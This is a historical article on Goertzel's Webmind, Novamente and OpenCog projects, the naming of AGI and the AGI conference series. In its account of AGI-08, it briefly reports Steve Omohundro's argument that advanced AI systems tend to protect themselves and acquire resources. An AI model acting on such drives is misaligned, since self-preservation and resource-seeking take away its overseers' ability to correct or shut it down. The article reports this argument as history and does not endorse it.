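# From Webmind to OpenCog: Ben Goertzel's startup, open-source AGI and the AGI conferences

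## From Webmind to Novamente, 1997–2007

Webmind Inc. was a New York software company that tried to build a thinking machine. The mathematician Ben Goertzel started it with friends in 1997, and it closed in April 2001 before the machine was finished. Goertzel and some of the engineers then founded a second company, Novamente LLC, whose code became the basis of OpenCog, an open-source project that began in 2008. All three projects aimed to build what is now called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is software that can learn and solve problems across many domains, whereas most AI handles a single task such as chess or medical diagnosis. Researchers still dispute the definition of AGI. Goertzel defines it as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, a definition he brought to Webmind and kept afterwards.

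Few people were working on artificial general intelligence in the 1990s. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, attribute this to the field's history. AI researchers set out in the mid-twentieth century to build general intelligence, had little to show for it by the early 1970s, and split into specialties such as logic, neural networks and computer vision. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, the engineer who ran Webmind's Brazilian office, thought that these specialties already had many of the necessary parts but that almost nobody was trying to put them together.

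### The company

Goertzel had a doctorate from Temple University and had held university posts in mathematics, computer science and psychology in the United States, New Zealand and Australia. He formed the company in early 1997 with Lisa Pazer, a Wall Street analyst who had come across his research on the web, according to a trade-press report by Rogers. It was first called Intelligenesis. The fullest history is Goertzel's essay *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (2001), which he dated one week after the company closed. It is a founder's account of his own failure, frank about money and much more hopeful about the software. Seed money from Pazer's family arrived in early 1998, enough for a few months. The company planned to support itself until it had built a thinking machine by using pieces of the unfinished program to predict financial markets from news text and price data. A newspaper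 column brought in private investors, and venture capital followed in 1999. A partner at the first venture firm told prospective backers that, at worst, they would have been in on "a really interesting swindle".

In April 1999 the company appointed Andy Siciliano, a former derivatives trader, as chief executive (Intelligenesis, 1999). The Market Predictor was nearly impossible to sell, even with Siciliano's reputation, because every trading firm had already met plenty of people who claimed to have a system that beat the market. So the company turned to tools for sorting and searching documents. One customer used its Classification System to sort Internet messages about companies into positive and negative. At one point the company had 130 staff, 60 of them in Brazil. Then the technology market collapsed, an overseas media company withdrew from a funding deal after eight months of negotiation,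 and a replacement round fell through. Webmind closed on 2 April 2001.

The quality of the products is hard to judge. Goertzel put the Classification System's accuracy at 98%, against 40 to 60% for its rivals, but described no test. Webmind Inc. announced that the Market Predictor was running a small hedge fund at "a healthy profit". Two months later, Goertzel cited a track record of eleven months of paper trading, simulated trades with no money at stake. In April he attributed much of Webmind's failure to bad timing and weak marketing. By June, Goertzel (2001) conceded in *Cognitive Bioscience*, an email seeking investors for his next venture, that Webmind "never had a credible business model". The June explanation seems more accurate, because the AI work consumed money every month and earned none, and the products had found only a few customers.

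### How the AI Engine worked

In *WebMind*, an early paper for business readers, Goertzel promised software that would evolve its own "digital intuition". He based this on a theory of mind that he had developed in four academic books and named the psynet model (psy for mind, net for network). In this theory, a mind is a large population of small agents. Each agent recognises patterns in the world or in other agents, creates new agents that embody those patterns, and passes attention to related agents. Because memory is finite, the mind must forget most details, but it keeps useful generalisations and fills the gaps by reasoning. In *The Webmind AI Engine*, Goertzel (2001) gives the example of a mind that does not remember any particular bird falling but can still conclude that birds can fall from "birds fly" and "flying objects can fall".

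Goertzel admitted that the theory gave a builder only a general direction. In 1994 he had written a prototype that did little except exhaust the computer's memory. Goertzel and Pennachin list a 1994 program called Antimagicians, which was presumably the same one. It had almost no built-in structure. They had expected the structures of a mind to emerge from experience, but none did. The Webmind AI Engine therefore started with much more built-in structure.

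The bottom layer, called the Mind OS, managed several kinds of agent. Nodes stood for things such as a text, a series of prices, a concept or a procedure, and links stood for relations between them, such as similarity or inheritance (the relation of "bird" to "animal"). Other agents spread attention through the network or moved from node to node building new links. By 2001 the system had about a hundred types of node and a dozen types of link.

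A set of processes ran in parallel on this shared network. Activation spread along the links, much as in a neural network. A formula turned each node's activation and recent usefulness into an importance score, which determined how much processor time the node received. A reasoning process picked important nodes it had not visited lately and looked for logical relations between them. Other processes merged or split nodes to make new concepts. The hardest job was learning procedures, which the team called schemas. The program chose an important goal that it was failing to meet, collected procedures that had served similar goals, and crossed and mutated them to try to produce a better one. It discarded unimportant nodes and links.

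The team grouped these abilities into modules for reasoning, language, evolutionary learning, and feelings and goals. The reasoning module borrowed heavily from Pei Wang's Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System. Wang was the company's first paid employee, and he and his colleague Shane Legg later helped shape the wider field. The team had the most trouble with language. The engineers first tried to have the program extract grammar from raw text, but this worked badly, so they used rules written by linguists instead. Goertzel regarded these rules as a stopgap because the program could not revise them from experience. His solution was "Baby Webmind", a simple world of files and directories in which a human teacher would chat with the program and press buttons to reward or punish it. The program was supposed to understand "moving to a new house" by analogy with moving a file. Baby Webmind did not yet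 work when the company closed.

During 1999 the growing number of agent types strained the code so much that Goertzel decided to have the core rewritten from scratch, and he gave the job to the Brazilian office. Pennachin had joined the year before as a 21-year-old student in Belo Horizonte, after answering an online advertisement with an offer to work for a month without pay. His first assignment was to repair Goertzel's code for evolving agents, and the office grew around him. Between autumn 1999 and early 2000, his group worked with Goertzel and other veterans to produce a new engine with the same conceptual design but better engineering.

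### Version 0.5 and the missing quarter

At the start of 2001 the team finished version 0.5, the first to run all the modules together across many machines. It could hold millions of nodes and billions of links, but it had two serious faults. Hundreds of numerical parameters governed its behaviour, including how speculative its inferences should be and how attention should spread, and they affected one another in ways that were hard to work out. The system was also hundreds of times too slow for anyone to start teaching it. Finding good parameter values takes a great many trial runs, and the system was too slow to do them.

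One of the Brazilian engineers then recoded the most critical thought processes in about 5,000 lines of C, while the existing system had more than 750,000 lines of Java. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because most of the Java handled communication between machines, load balancing and similar tasks that the C version would still need. Even so, the part meant to do the thinking was small enough for one programmer to extract and rebuild. Goertzel expected this and related changes to make the system faster by several orders of magnitude.

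Goertzel called the engine a "¾ finished thinking machine". That may be about right for the amount of code written, since by his account nearly all of it existed by the end of 2000, but it is very doubtful that the engine was three-quarters of the way to thinking. He acknowledged that the system's inefficiency had kept the team from testing all of its processes in realistic situations or in interesting combinations. According to the psynet model, intelligence comes from that combination of processes, so the unfinished quarter included the whole test of the theory, as well as the learning from experience that was meant to turn an infant program into an adult one.

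His forecasts deserve the same caution. The company had planned to finish in mid-2002. In April 2001 Goertzel estimated that the work would take 18 to 24 months if funding came through, and that a program able to rewrite its own source code would follow a couple of years later.

### What survived the closure

When the company announced its likely bankruptcy, more than 30 Brazilian engineers and a handful of New Yorkers were still working, many of them without pay. The New Zealand office planned to rebuild the Classification System and sell it, and the market-prediction fund split off. One programmer went home to Bulgaria, where he expected to build a thinking machine alone in three months.

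By late June the group around Goertzel had shrunk to about a dozen. He was raising money for a company called Cognitive Bioscience, with Pennachin in charge of engineering and Stephan Vladimir Bugaj, another Webmind manager, in charge of products. Most of the technical staff were still in Belo Horizonte, where labour cost about a third as much as in the United States. The firm would sell software for analysing gene and protein data and spend the profits on general AI. Goertzel also thought molecular biology was suited to an early AI because it offers an immense variety of data that a program can study without human senses or common sense. He asked for $1 million and projected revenues of $20 million to $80 million or more for 2003.

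The name Cognitive Bioscience seems not to have lasted, but part of the plan did. Its software, Biomind, gave its name to a company that Goertzel also ran, and Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Ben Goertzel* records licences to the US Centers for Disease Control and the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. The general AI work went into Novamente LLC, whose name combines "new mind" with the Portuguese word for "again". In *Goertzel CV May 2021*, Goertzel (2021) dates his time as the company's chief executive and chief scientist from 2001 to 2011 and mentions 15 programmers and scientists. Conscious Robots' *Ben Goertzel* (2008) puts the staff at more than 20 and lists past and current clients including the defence contractor Northrop Grumman, a hospital of the National Institutes of Health and the virtual-worlds studio Electric Sheep.

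A small core of Webmind's people carried over to Novamente, as did much of the design. Novamente kept the psynet model, the definition of intelligence, the common network of nodes and links, the competition for attention, and the plan to raise the program like a child. The biggest change was in how the theory was turned into software. Webmind's programmers had turned the agents of the psynet model directly into software objects, and Goertzel and Pennachin concluded that this mapping had caused Webmind's serious inefficiency. In Novamente, nodes and links are mostly data, and a modest number of separate processes called MindAgents work through them. C++ replaced the Java agent framework. Probability theory became the basis of reasoning, a departure from Wang, who argued that it does not suit a system that must always act on too little knowledge.

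There is much less evidence that code was carried over. In June 2001 a large firm and Siciliano were preparing to buy Webmind's intellectual property out of bankruptcy. Goertzel had agreed in principle to give the new owners a share of Cognitive Bioscience in return for free use of Webmind's designs and code. The parties were still negotiating the percentage and could not settle it until the bankruptcy was over. No published account appears to record a final agreement. Goertzel said at the time that he had more use for the designs than for most of the code. His team was rewriting the system in C on a completely different architecture, and three people had finished about a third of it in two months. If any code did pass from one company to the other, it was most likely the 5,000-line C core. It isn't clear who owned that core, since the engineer wrote it within weeks of the closure.

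### The Novamente engine

Goertzel and Pennachin estimated that about two-thirds of the Novamente design came from existing specialised methods. In Novamente, all the methods work at the same time on one store of knowledge, so each can alter what the others are doing. This is harder to build and tune than a system in which each method runs in its own program and passes finished results to the others, as Goertzel and Pennachin had learned from version 0.5. They chose it because they believed that no looser arrangement could produce general intelligence.

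The store is made up of atoms, which are either nodes or links. A link that connects "bird" to "flying thing", for example, has a truth value with two parts. The strength, say 0.8, is the proportion of birds that fly, and the confidence reflects how much evidence supports it. The link also has an attention value, in which short-term importance determines how much processor time the atom gets now and long-term importance determines whether it is worth keeping in memory. Without some such rationing, the reasoning process would have to cover every possible pair of atoms, and a million atoms make roughly 500 billion pairs.

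Looks, Goertzel and Pennachin (2004), in *Novamente*, presented the architecture at a symposium on human-level intelligence. The reasoning method was then probabilistic term logic. It later took the name Probabilistic Logic Networks, or PLN. Its basic step is deduction, which estimates the strength of a link from A to C out of the links from A to B and from B to C. Write s(AB) for the proportion of A's that are also B's, and s(B) for the proportion of all things that are B's. The rule is:

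s(AC) = s(AB)·s(BC) + (1 − s(AB))·(s(C) − s(B)·s(BC)) / (1 − s(B))

The first term covers the A's that are B's, and the second covers the A's that are not. Goertzel's falling birds can illustrate this. Suppose a world has 1,000 objects, of which 200 fly, so s(B) = 0.2, and 300 have fallen, so s(C) = 0.3. Of the fliers, 90% have fallen, which is 180 objects. That leaves 120 fallen objects among the 800 that do not fly, or 15%. Suppose also that 80% of birds fly. The flying birds contribute 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and the flightless ones 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, which gives an estimate that 75% of birds have fallen.

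The calculation assumes that, among fliers and non-fliers alike, birds are as likely to have fallen as anything else. This can be entirely wrong. Suppose there are 25 birds, 20 of which fly. If none of the 25 has ever fallen, and those 20 are the only fliers that haven't, the formula's inputs are unchanged and it still gives 0.75, but the true proportion of birds that have fallen is zero. To avoid the assumption, the system would have to store how often every combination of properties occurs, and the number of combinations doubles with each added property. PLN instead uses a rule that needs only four numbers, at the risk of error. If the system later gets direct evidence about birds, it can correct the estimate.

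Deduction works on knowledge the system already has, so Novamente used an evolutionary method to find new procedures and concepts. Webmind had also used one, but Novamente's was more efficient. Ordinary evolutionary programming crosses and mutates programs more or less at random. In 2004 the engine used an extended form of the Bayesian Optimization Algorithm, which builds a statistical model of what the best candidates so far have in common and draws new candidates from that model. Moshe Looks developed this approach into MOSES in a 2006 doctoral thesis at Washington University.

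MOSES starts from a simple program and rewrites it in a standard form, so that programs that do the same thing tend to look the same. It then marks the places where a piece could be added, removed or exchanged. Each combination of changes gives a candidate program, which MOSES runs and scores. Unlike blind mutation, MOSES uses a statistical model to find which changes do well together. The best programs of one round become starting points for the next.

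In 2007 Goertzel and Pennachin described Novamente as completely designed and partly implemented. They estimated that the rest of the implementation would take one to two years, followed by a period of teaching. Goertzel had made a similar forecast for Webmind in 2001. By 2007 the engine was being used commercially to analyse genetic data and to extract information from text for national security work. But for the genetic work, engineers supplied by hand the control procedures that the system was meant to learn. Goertzel and Pennachin acknowledged that an engine deployed in this way could not develop anywhere near its full general intelligence.

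## How AGI got its name and its conferences, 2002–2026

The book in which Goertzel and Pennachin described Novamente also gave the field its name, though its working title was "Real AI". They started on it in about 2001, asking for chapters from researchers who still wanted to build thinking machines. Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, says he knew that "Real AI" was too controversial. It also wasn't quite fair, since he was doing specialised work himself, such as applying machine learning to genetic data, which he regarded as real AI of a different kind. In about 2002 he emailed friends to ask for a better title. Shane Legg, a former Webmind employee, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not much like it but preferred it to the other suggestions.

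The obvious alternative was "strong AI", which the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was using for much the same thing. The editors thought it needlessly insulting to imply that existing systems were weak when one of them was Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion. They also objected that philosophers already used the term for the claim, named and rejected by John Searle, that a computer running the right program would really have a mind. Someone can try to build a machine that solves problems in many domains without taking a view on that claim. "General intelligence" was a reference to the g factor, the general ability that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests. Goertzel admitted that all three words of the new name had faults. "Artificial" suggests a tool, no real system can be completely general, and outside abstract mathematics nobody has a clear idea of what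 intelligence is.

It is less certain who thought of the phrase. In a 2020 interview, excerpted in AI Podcast Clips' *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, Goertzel could no longer remember whether it was Legg or Peter Voss, a Californian AI entrepreneur on the same email list. Pei Wang had wanted "general artificial intelligence", which follows the Chinese word order, but the others thought Americans would laugh at the acronym. Voss said on Intel's podcast *What That Means* (2024) that he, Goertzel and Legg had chosen the title together. These accounts can all be true if Legg suggested the phrase and the others helped settle on it. But they are memories of a private discussion, told between nine and 22 years later, and the earliest account credits Legg alone.

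Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland had used the phrase before any of the three, in a 1997 paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. In the paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, he warned that self-replicating factories and "artificial general intelligence" could start an arms race in which each side would feel pressure to strike first. However, it was Goertzel and his colleagues who brought the term into wider use. Goertzel heard about Gubrud's paper only after his own book was out.

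Goertzel dates the book to 2005, and other sources give 2006 or 2007. Its publisher, Springer, lists a hardcover publication date of 30 November 2006 and a copyright date of 2007. In the preface, Goertzel and Pennachin wrote that this body of work had never had a name and that they were now naming it.

### The workshop and the first conferences

Six months before the book came out, the Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute (AGIRI) held the first meeting under the new name, a workshop in Washington, DC, on 20 and 21 May 2006 (dblp bibliography, *AGI 2006*). About 40 researchers came, according to Wang's overview of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence: A gentle introduction* (2026). Goertzel and Wang edited the proceedings, *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), in which Goertzel gives Bruce Klein most of the credit for making the workshop happen.

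Four of that volume's 17 chapters concern the Novamente engine or its reasoning method, and Moshe Looks wrote another on MOSES. In his preface Goertzel says that the 2006 book had described Novamente in fairly abstract terms, whereas the new chapters reported specific mathematical and experimental results. In one experiment, the Novamente team taught the engine to play fetch in a simulated 3D world by giving it repeated partial rewards. The result was narrow because the team used only probabilistic reasoning and a simple pattern finder. They left out evolutionary learning and the allocation of attention to show what the reasoning could do by itself. In another chapter, Goertzel explains how he expected all the processes to cooperate in the finished engine during an Easter egg hunt. The design depended on combining these processes, but neither these chapters nor Webmind had tested the combination.

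Richard Loosemore's chapter gave a reason to expect trouble with such a combination. He argued that in a complex system, it may be impossible to work out the behaviour of the whole from the rules its parts follow. If intelligence is like this, designers cannot derive good rules in advance and have to find them by systematic experiment. Webmind's engineers had met a very similar problem with their system's hundreds of interacting parameters.

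A full conference, AGI-08, followed in Memphis on 1–3 March 2008. Wang, Goertzel and Franklin (2008) edited the *Proceedings of the First Conference on Artificial General Intelligence* and counted 49 accepted papers. Stan Franklin, of the University of Memphis, had developed LIDA, a model of the mind combining several psychological theories. Goertzel was an author of only three of the 32 full-length papers. Among the others, John Laird wrote about extending Soar, a long-running general architecture for intelligent programs, and Ronald Arkin described how to build ethical limits into armed robots. Matthew Taylor, Gregory Kuhlmann and Peter Stone wrote about transfer learning, in which a program applies what it learned on one task to another. The workshop papers included a case for open-source AI, the first presentation of OpenCog, and Steve Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives", which argued that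 advanced AI systems of almost any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources.

AGI-09 took place in Arlington, Virginia. The same year, the group launched the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, which is peer-reviewed and free to read, and set up the AGI Society, the nonprofit that now runs the conferences. Wang explains that the group organised its own meetings because its view of intelligence was not widely accepted in mainstream AI.

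The papers at AGI-08 came from many groups, but the organisation has remained closely tied to Goertzel. He chairs the AGI Society, and authors with questions about the 2026 conference had to write to an address at SingularityNET, an AI company he heads. The society's *The 19th Annual AGI Conference* lists four paper prizes for 2025, worth only $3,500 altogether. Three were named after the society, Springer and the OpenCog Foundation, and the fourth was the Kurzweil Prize.

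The series did not grow steadily. According to Springer's page for the 2019 proceedings, the organisers of that year's conference in Shenzhen accepted 16 full papers and five posters from 30 submissions. This was fewer than half the number of papers in 2008. The 2025 conference in Reykjavik received 179 submissions, about six times as many as in 2019, and its proceedings contain 72 full papers.

AGI-26 met at San Francisco State University on 27–30 July 2026. Iklé, Franz and colleagues (2026), who edited the proceedings, chose 60 papers from 167 submissions. The organisers say the conference usually draws more than 500 people, including those who watch online. The AGI Society's call for papers, *AGI-26* (2026), proposed special sessions on hybrids of neural networks and symbolic reasoning, on practical early AGI systems, and on predictive coding and active inference, two theories from neuroscience.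 In predictive coding, a network learns by predicting its inputs and correcting its errors. In active inference, an agent also chooses actions to make its predictions come true or reduce its uncertainty. The list of topics did not mention large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The editors saw in the accepted papers a common search for the fundamental structure of AGI through embodiment and theories of knowledge.

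### Pei Wang and Shane Legg

Wang did more to build this community than any other Webmind veteran except Goertzel. He wrote for the first book, co-edited the proceedings of the workshop and AGI-08, and still maintains the introductory overview for newcomers to the field.

Wang continued to focus his own research on the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS). He designed it to work without ever having enough knowledge or computing time, so it has to learn from experience and reason in small steps, each of which it can justify. He has been building it in four stages, at each stage giving the logic a more expressive language and more inference rules, then adapting the memory and control to suit. Wang, who had been a doctoral student of the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, brought the ideas behind NARS to Webmind.

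Wang and Goertzel ended up with opposite strategies. Wang classifies Goertzel's OpenCog as "integrated", meaning that its designers first draw up an architecture and then fill its modules using various techniques. The difficulty is specifying and coordinating the modules. Wang takes a "unified" path, starting from a core system with a single technique and extending it step by step. The risk is that one technique may not be enough.

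Legg moved towards mathematics. He joined Webmind in 1998, finished a doctoral thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence* in 2008 and co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google, in 2010, according to *AI Talk*, a 3M Health Information Systems blog. His doctoral supervisor was Marcus Hutter, who invented AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent. AIXI combines decision theory, which describes how to choose actions when the probabilities are known, with Ray Solomonoff's theory of how to predict the continuation of any sequence. Hutter argues that no unbiased agent could be more intelligent, but nobody can build AIXI because it would need infinite computing power. Legg and Hutter also contributed a collection of 70-odd definitions of intelligence to the 2006 workshop volume.

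Legg worked for Goertzel in the late 1990s, helped him with a title and wrote for one of his books. This shows a shared interest and continuing contact, but not that Legg took any technical idea from Webmind to DeepMind. AIXI, the work closest to Legg's doctorate, has a different origin from the psynet model and doesn't depend on any of its mechanisms.

### Did they found the field?

Wang dates the start of AGI as a research field to Goertzel and Pennachin's book. The organisers of AGI-26 went further and advertised their speakers as "The People Who Defined AGI".

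The aim of AGI is as old as AI. The roboticist Rodney Brooks recounts that John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Wang says that many of his colleagues see AGI as simply the original AI, with a "G" added to distinguish it from the problem-specific work that had come to be called AI.

Some researchers had kept pursuing that aim in the meantime. Cyc and Soar both began in the 1980s, long before Webmind. The Cyc team set out to encode at least a million common-sense facts, about everything from weather to money, in a formal language because they believed a general AI system would need them. Soar's designers ideally wanted a system that used all its relevant knowledge on every task. Finding that knowledge takes too long as the store grows, so they looked for the best practical approximation, and for many years they tried to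 use only one learning mechanism. When Laird presented Soar in Memphis in 2008, the project was older than anything his hosts had built.

Mainstream researchers were also returning to the subject independently, in a revival that Wang dates to roughly 2004 to 2007. Marvin Minsky, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, published *The Emotion Machine* in 2006. In *Artificial General Intelligence: Hope or Hype?*, Andrew Ng recalls helping to organise a workshop on human-level AI at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, at around this time. Novamente had appeared in 2004 at a symposium on human-level intelligence that Goertzel's group had not organised.

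The group's contribution was still substantial, because it gave scattered projects a common name, and then a yearly meeting, a journal and a society, all of which have lasted. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, the interviewer Liron Shapira says that Goertzel "has helped organize AGI as a research field", which fits the evidence better than saying he founded it. Even the organising had limits, since the community, as Wang concedes, has not yet converged on a common objective or technology.

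Many AI researchers doubted that AGI should be a field at all. In their introduction to the 2006 workshop volume, Wang and Goertzel answered eight objections, including that general intelligence does not exist, that the work was premature, and that AGI was nothing but hype. As part of their answer, they defined a general system as one with the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given the right experience, not one that can solve every problem. This is a fair reply to critics of the idea of an all-purpose problem solver, but it leaves open how much experience a system would need and whether anyone could provide it.

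In the preface Goertzel addressed the charge that AGI research was premature. He acknowledged that nobody had built a program with anything like human-level general intelligence, but said researchers now had enough tools to think about one in detail and make serious attempts at engineering it. That was a reasonable case for starting work. The charge of hype was harder to answer, because Goertzel's own forecasts supported it. In the same preface he was confident that the field would look "dramatically advanced" within two or three years, although he had already missed his Webmind forecast. Wang has been more careful, treating any claim that AGI will arrive in a certain year as a personal opinion because researchers have not agreed on how to measure it. The argument continued beyond the first decade of conferences, and in 2020 an article by Will Douglas Heaven in *MIT Technology Review* still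 presented AGI as the most divisive idea in AI.

### How the meaning moved towards language models

The wider public learned the term through large language models. In 2023 Microsoft researchers published a paper on GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI had just released. "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" argued that the model's range of abilities made it an early and incomplete form of AGI. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, OpenAI's own executives disagreed and said that AGI was years or decades away. Wang complains that many people, influenced by the media and large companies, now treat "AGI" and "large language model" as the same thing and have never heard of the alternatives.

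Wang traces the confusion to different readings of "general". If a general system is one that can solve every problem humans can solve, language models look like the right path. He calls this reading intuitive and widely accepted, but notes the criticism that it makes humans the standard and judges a system only by its behaviour. Researchers who work on AIXI define a general system as one that can solve all computable problems. This definition is exact, but such a system is impossible to build. NARS embodies a looser idea, that a general system can *try* to solve any problem it can represent, even if it performs much worse than a person.

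Wang has a stake in this, since NARS is one of the alternatives the public overlooks. But he is right about the history, because the people who popularised the term were thinking of many designs and could not have had today's chatbots in mind. The term can still apply to language models, and Wang himself lists ChatGPT among the representative AGI projects, beside Cyc, Soar and OpenCog. Goertzel's definition also allows them, because it concerns only what a system can achieve.

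After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. The AGI Society objected in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had specified a definition or a test. It then compared the model's results with tests that researchers had proposed over the years.

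Astra did very well on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a program has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goals without instructions. It scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% when its reasoning was preserved between requests, and on 96% of the levels it needed fewer actions than the median human. The benchmark's makers had cautioned that even a perfect score should not count as proof of AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who spoke at AGI-26, answered Huang with a stricter standard, a list of ten very different tasks he had drawn up with Miles Brundage. Completing eight of them would provide strong evidence of generality.

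The society did not choose among these standards and said that no generally accepted test for AGI exists. A survey at its 2020 conference had covered many proposed tests, from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, to whether a robot can make coffee or earn a degree.

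## The launch of OpenCog and the Singularity Institute's support, 2008–2012

Goertzel and David Hart, who ran a company called Atlantis Blue, presented OpenCog at AGI-08 in March 2008 with the backing of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. This California nonprofit, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worked towards what it called Friendly AI, advanced AI designed to be reliably good for humans. Goertzel was already its director of research, and Bruce Klein, who had organised the 2006 workshop, was its director of outreach. But many people around the institute came to believe that anyone who built AGI without first proving it safe would probably kill everybody, while Goertzel wanted to get on with building it. The partnership did not last, and in 2010 he publicly attacked that belief.

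### A framework and a design

Hart and Goertzel's *OpenCog* (2008) described a framework for building AI systems, with only a starter set of thinking processes included. Its main parts were a knowledge store, a scheduler that divided processor time among the processes, and a plug-in system that let processes for thinking, perception and control work together. On the project's early wiki page, *The Open Cognition Project*, the developers likened the framework to an operating system. The knowledge store, called the AtomSpace, held nodes and links, as in Novamente. A program called the CogServer ran the plug-ins, including PLN for reasoning and MOSES for evolving programs.

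With such a framework, a researcher with a new algorithm could try it alongside other people's components without first writing a whole AI system. In the institute's newsletter, *February 2008 Update*, executive director Tyler Emerson (2008) named Linux and Python among the project's models. He promised that after version 1.0 the project would welcome replacement components and other architectures. Goertzel also had a practical motive. In a blog post reproduced on Open Hub, a directory of open-source projects, he complained that the big research funders had never favoured joining AI, robot and virtual-world software. He thought volunteers had a growing chance of getting it done.

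In August 2008 Goertzel published his own design for a mind to run on the framework, as an online book. Hart (2008) announced it in *OpenCog Prime Wikibook and Roadmap* as a "reference application". Goertzel first called the design OpenCogPrime, later CogPrime, and based it heavily on the one his company had been developing since 2001. From September he led weekly online discussions of the book, chapter by chapter. Because the design was separate from the framework, a researcher could use the AtomSpace and reject Goertzel's theory of mind altogether. For the same reason, the framework's usefulness is not evidence that CogPrime would work.

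### From announcement to public code

OpenCog has no single launch date. Some reference works give 21 January 2008, citing an entry near the start of the code's revision history. The Singularity Institute began paying programmers that month, but Emerson did not announce the project until 28 February, and said the team had not yet set a release date. The developers' group was still invite-only in April, Hart mentioned in *OpenCog Planet Blog* (2008), a discussion on its mailing list.

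The main body of code came out in May. On the 18th Hart asked the other developers, in *preparing to move opencog to public VCS* (2008), what they still had to do before moving it from a Vetta Labs repository. (A VCS, or version control system, records every change to a program.) Hart wanted to move the code by 23 May, the Friday before students paid by Google started work. Gama (2008), the project's full-time programmer, finished copying it to Launchpad, a public site for software projects, late on 20 May. The next day he reported that a short public address for the code worked, though he thought it was read-only.

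The best estimate for the release date is therefore 20 or 21 May 2008. The January entry probably records private work, because Gama's copying method normally carries over the older revision history. According to the wiki, the developers had been making parts of the framework available since March and planned a formal release for the second half of the year.

The public code mixed old and new work. Pitt, a doctoral student who worked on the project part-time, quoted Hart's instructions for labelling it (Pitt 2008). New work paid for by the institute carried the institute's copyright, and everything else carried Novamente's, dated 2002–2007. The Novamente dates start the year after Webmind closed, which fits the other signs that little or no Webmind code survived, but this is weak evidence because Hart wrote one notice for all the files rather than dating each one.

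Much of Novamente's software was still private. Only part of PLN was in the public code that summer, when one of the students worked with Pitt to move it over. In October, Goertzel (2008) told a sceptical correspondent that the program for chaining inferences combined old and new code, and that the PetBrain, which controlled dogs in a virtual world, had not been fully moved over.

Pitt had written the attention-allocation module from scratch. It treats importance as a currency. In each cycle, one process pays wages of short-term and long-term importance to the atoms in use and collects rent from atoms' balances. An atom that no other process uses therefore loses importance, and the system can eventually forget it. A second process passes short-term importance along links between associated atoms, and a third adjusts the strength of those links.

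A programmer who downloaded OpenCog in November 2009 thought it looked mostly empty, and found comments in the code saying that pieces were missing because Novamente had not released them. About a year and a half later, one of the project's leaders replied that the team had moved all the major features to OpenCog during 2008 and 2009, and that some other features had been written so hastily for commercial contracts that it was easier to start again. Both may have been right, since the programmer was describing an early copy. But the first public versions were of limited use to an outsider who wanted to test Goertzel's ideas.

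Hart and Goertzel had planned to license OpenCog under version 2 of the GNU General Public License, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version of a program to share its source code on the same terms. By April, Hart (2008) preferred the Affero version, which extends that requirement to anyone who offers a modified version as an online service, and in May he specified it for all the code. An exception let plug-ins with other licences connect to the core. Hart also proposed that contributors keep their copyright but grant a second one to the institute, so that it could license the core to Novamente and other companies for proprietary products without requiring them to share their changes.

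### The sponsors

The founding sponsors were the institute, which mainly gave money, and Novamente, which gave staff time and other resources. From January 2008 the institute paid Gama full-time and Pitt part-time, and Hart's copyright instructions mention a third programmer, Senna, whose work the institute also funded. Hart managed the project with Goertzel and was the institute's director of open source projects.

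Goertzel's title at the Singularity Institute suggests more authority than he had. In an October 2010 essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he wrote that he had taken the title when the Singularity Institute was helping to fund OpenCog, and that he had never directed any other research there. The Lifeboat Foundation, however, describes him as responsible for directing the Singularity Institute's whole research division. He seems to have held the title for about a year before OpenCog's launch, since Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, dates the appointment to early 2007.

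Nobody appears to have published how much the institute spent on OpenCog. In *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor reviewed the institute's tax filings, reported no figure for the project and urged the institute to itemise its programme spending. The donor found that between 2002 and 2009 the institute ran a deficit only in 2008, apparently by spending a surplus from 2007. The programmers' pay may account for some of that deficit. The institute's total expenses were around $500,000 a year in early 2011, so it is unlikely to have put more than a few hundred thousand dollars into OpenCog.

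Google also contributed through its Summer of Code programme, which pays students to work on open-source software. Applying was Hart's idea. In Google's *OpenCog and GSoC* (2008), the project reported that the company had funded 11 students. At least two of them worked on OpenBiomind, a related package for analysing biological data. The project singled out Filip Maric, who replaced the core of an English parser with a method that turns parsing into a logic problem with true-or-false variables. The new version found the best parses faster but needed a couple more months of work.

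### The safety case for openness

In the newsletter that announced the project, Emerson wrote that the deeper ethical problems would come only later, because the early software would fall far short of AGI. But he acknowledged that open source carried "obvious risks" as the system became more intelligent. As a counterargument, he cited Hibbard, who was about to argue in Memphis that a broad community could provide oversight that a small, closed team could not.

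In *Open Source AI*, Hibbard argued that whoever designs or pays for a superhuman AI is in effect acting for all of humanity, but has an enormous temptation to act for themselves instead. He wrote that societies control such agents by making their decisions visible, and that for AI the design has to be visible too.

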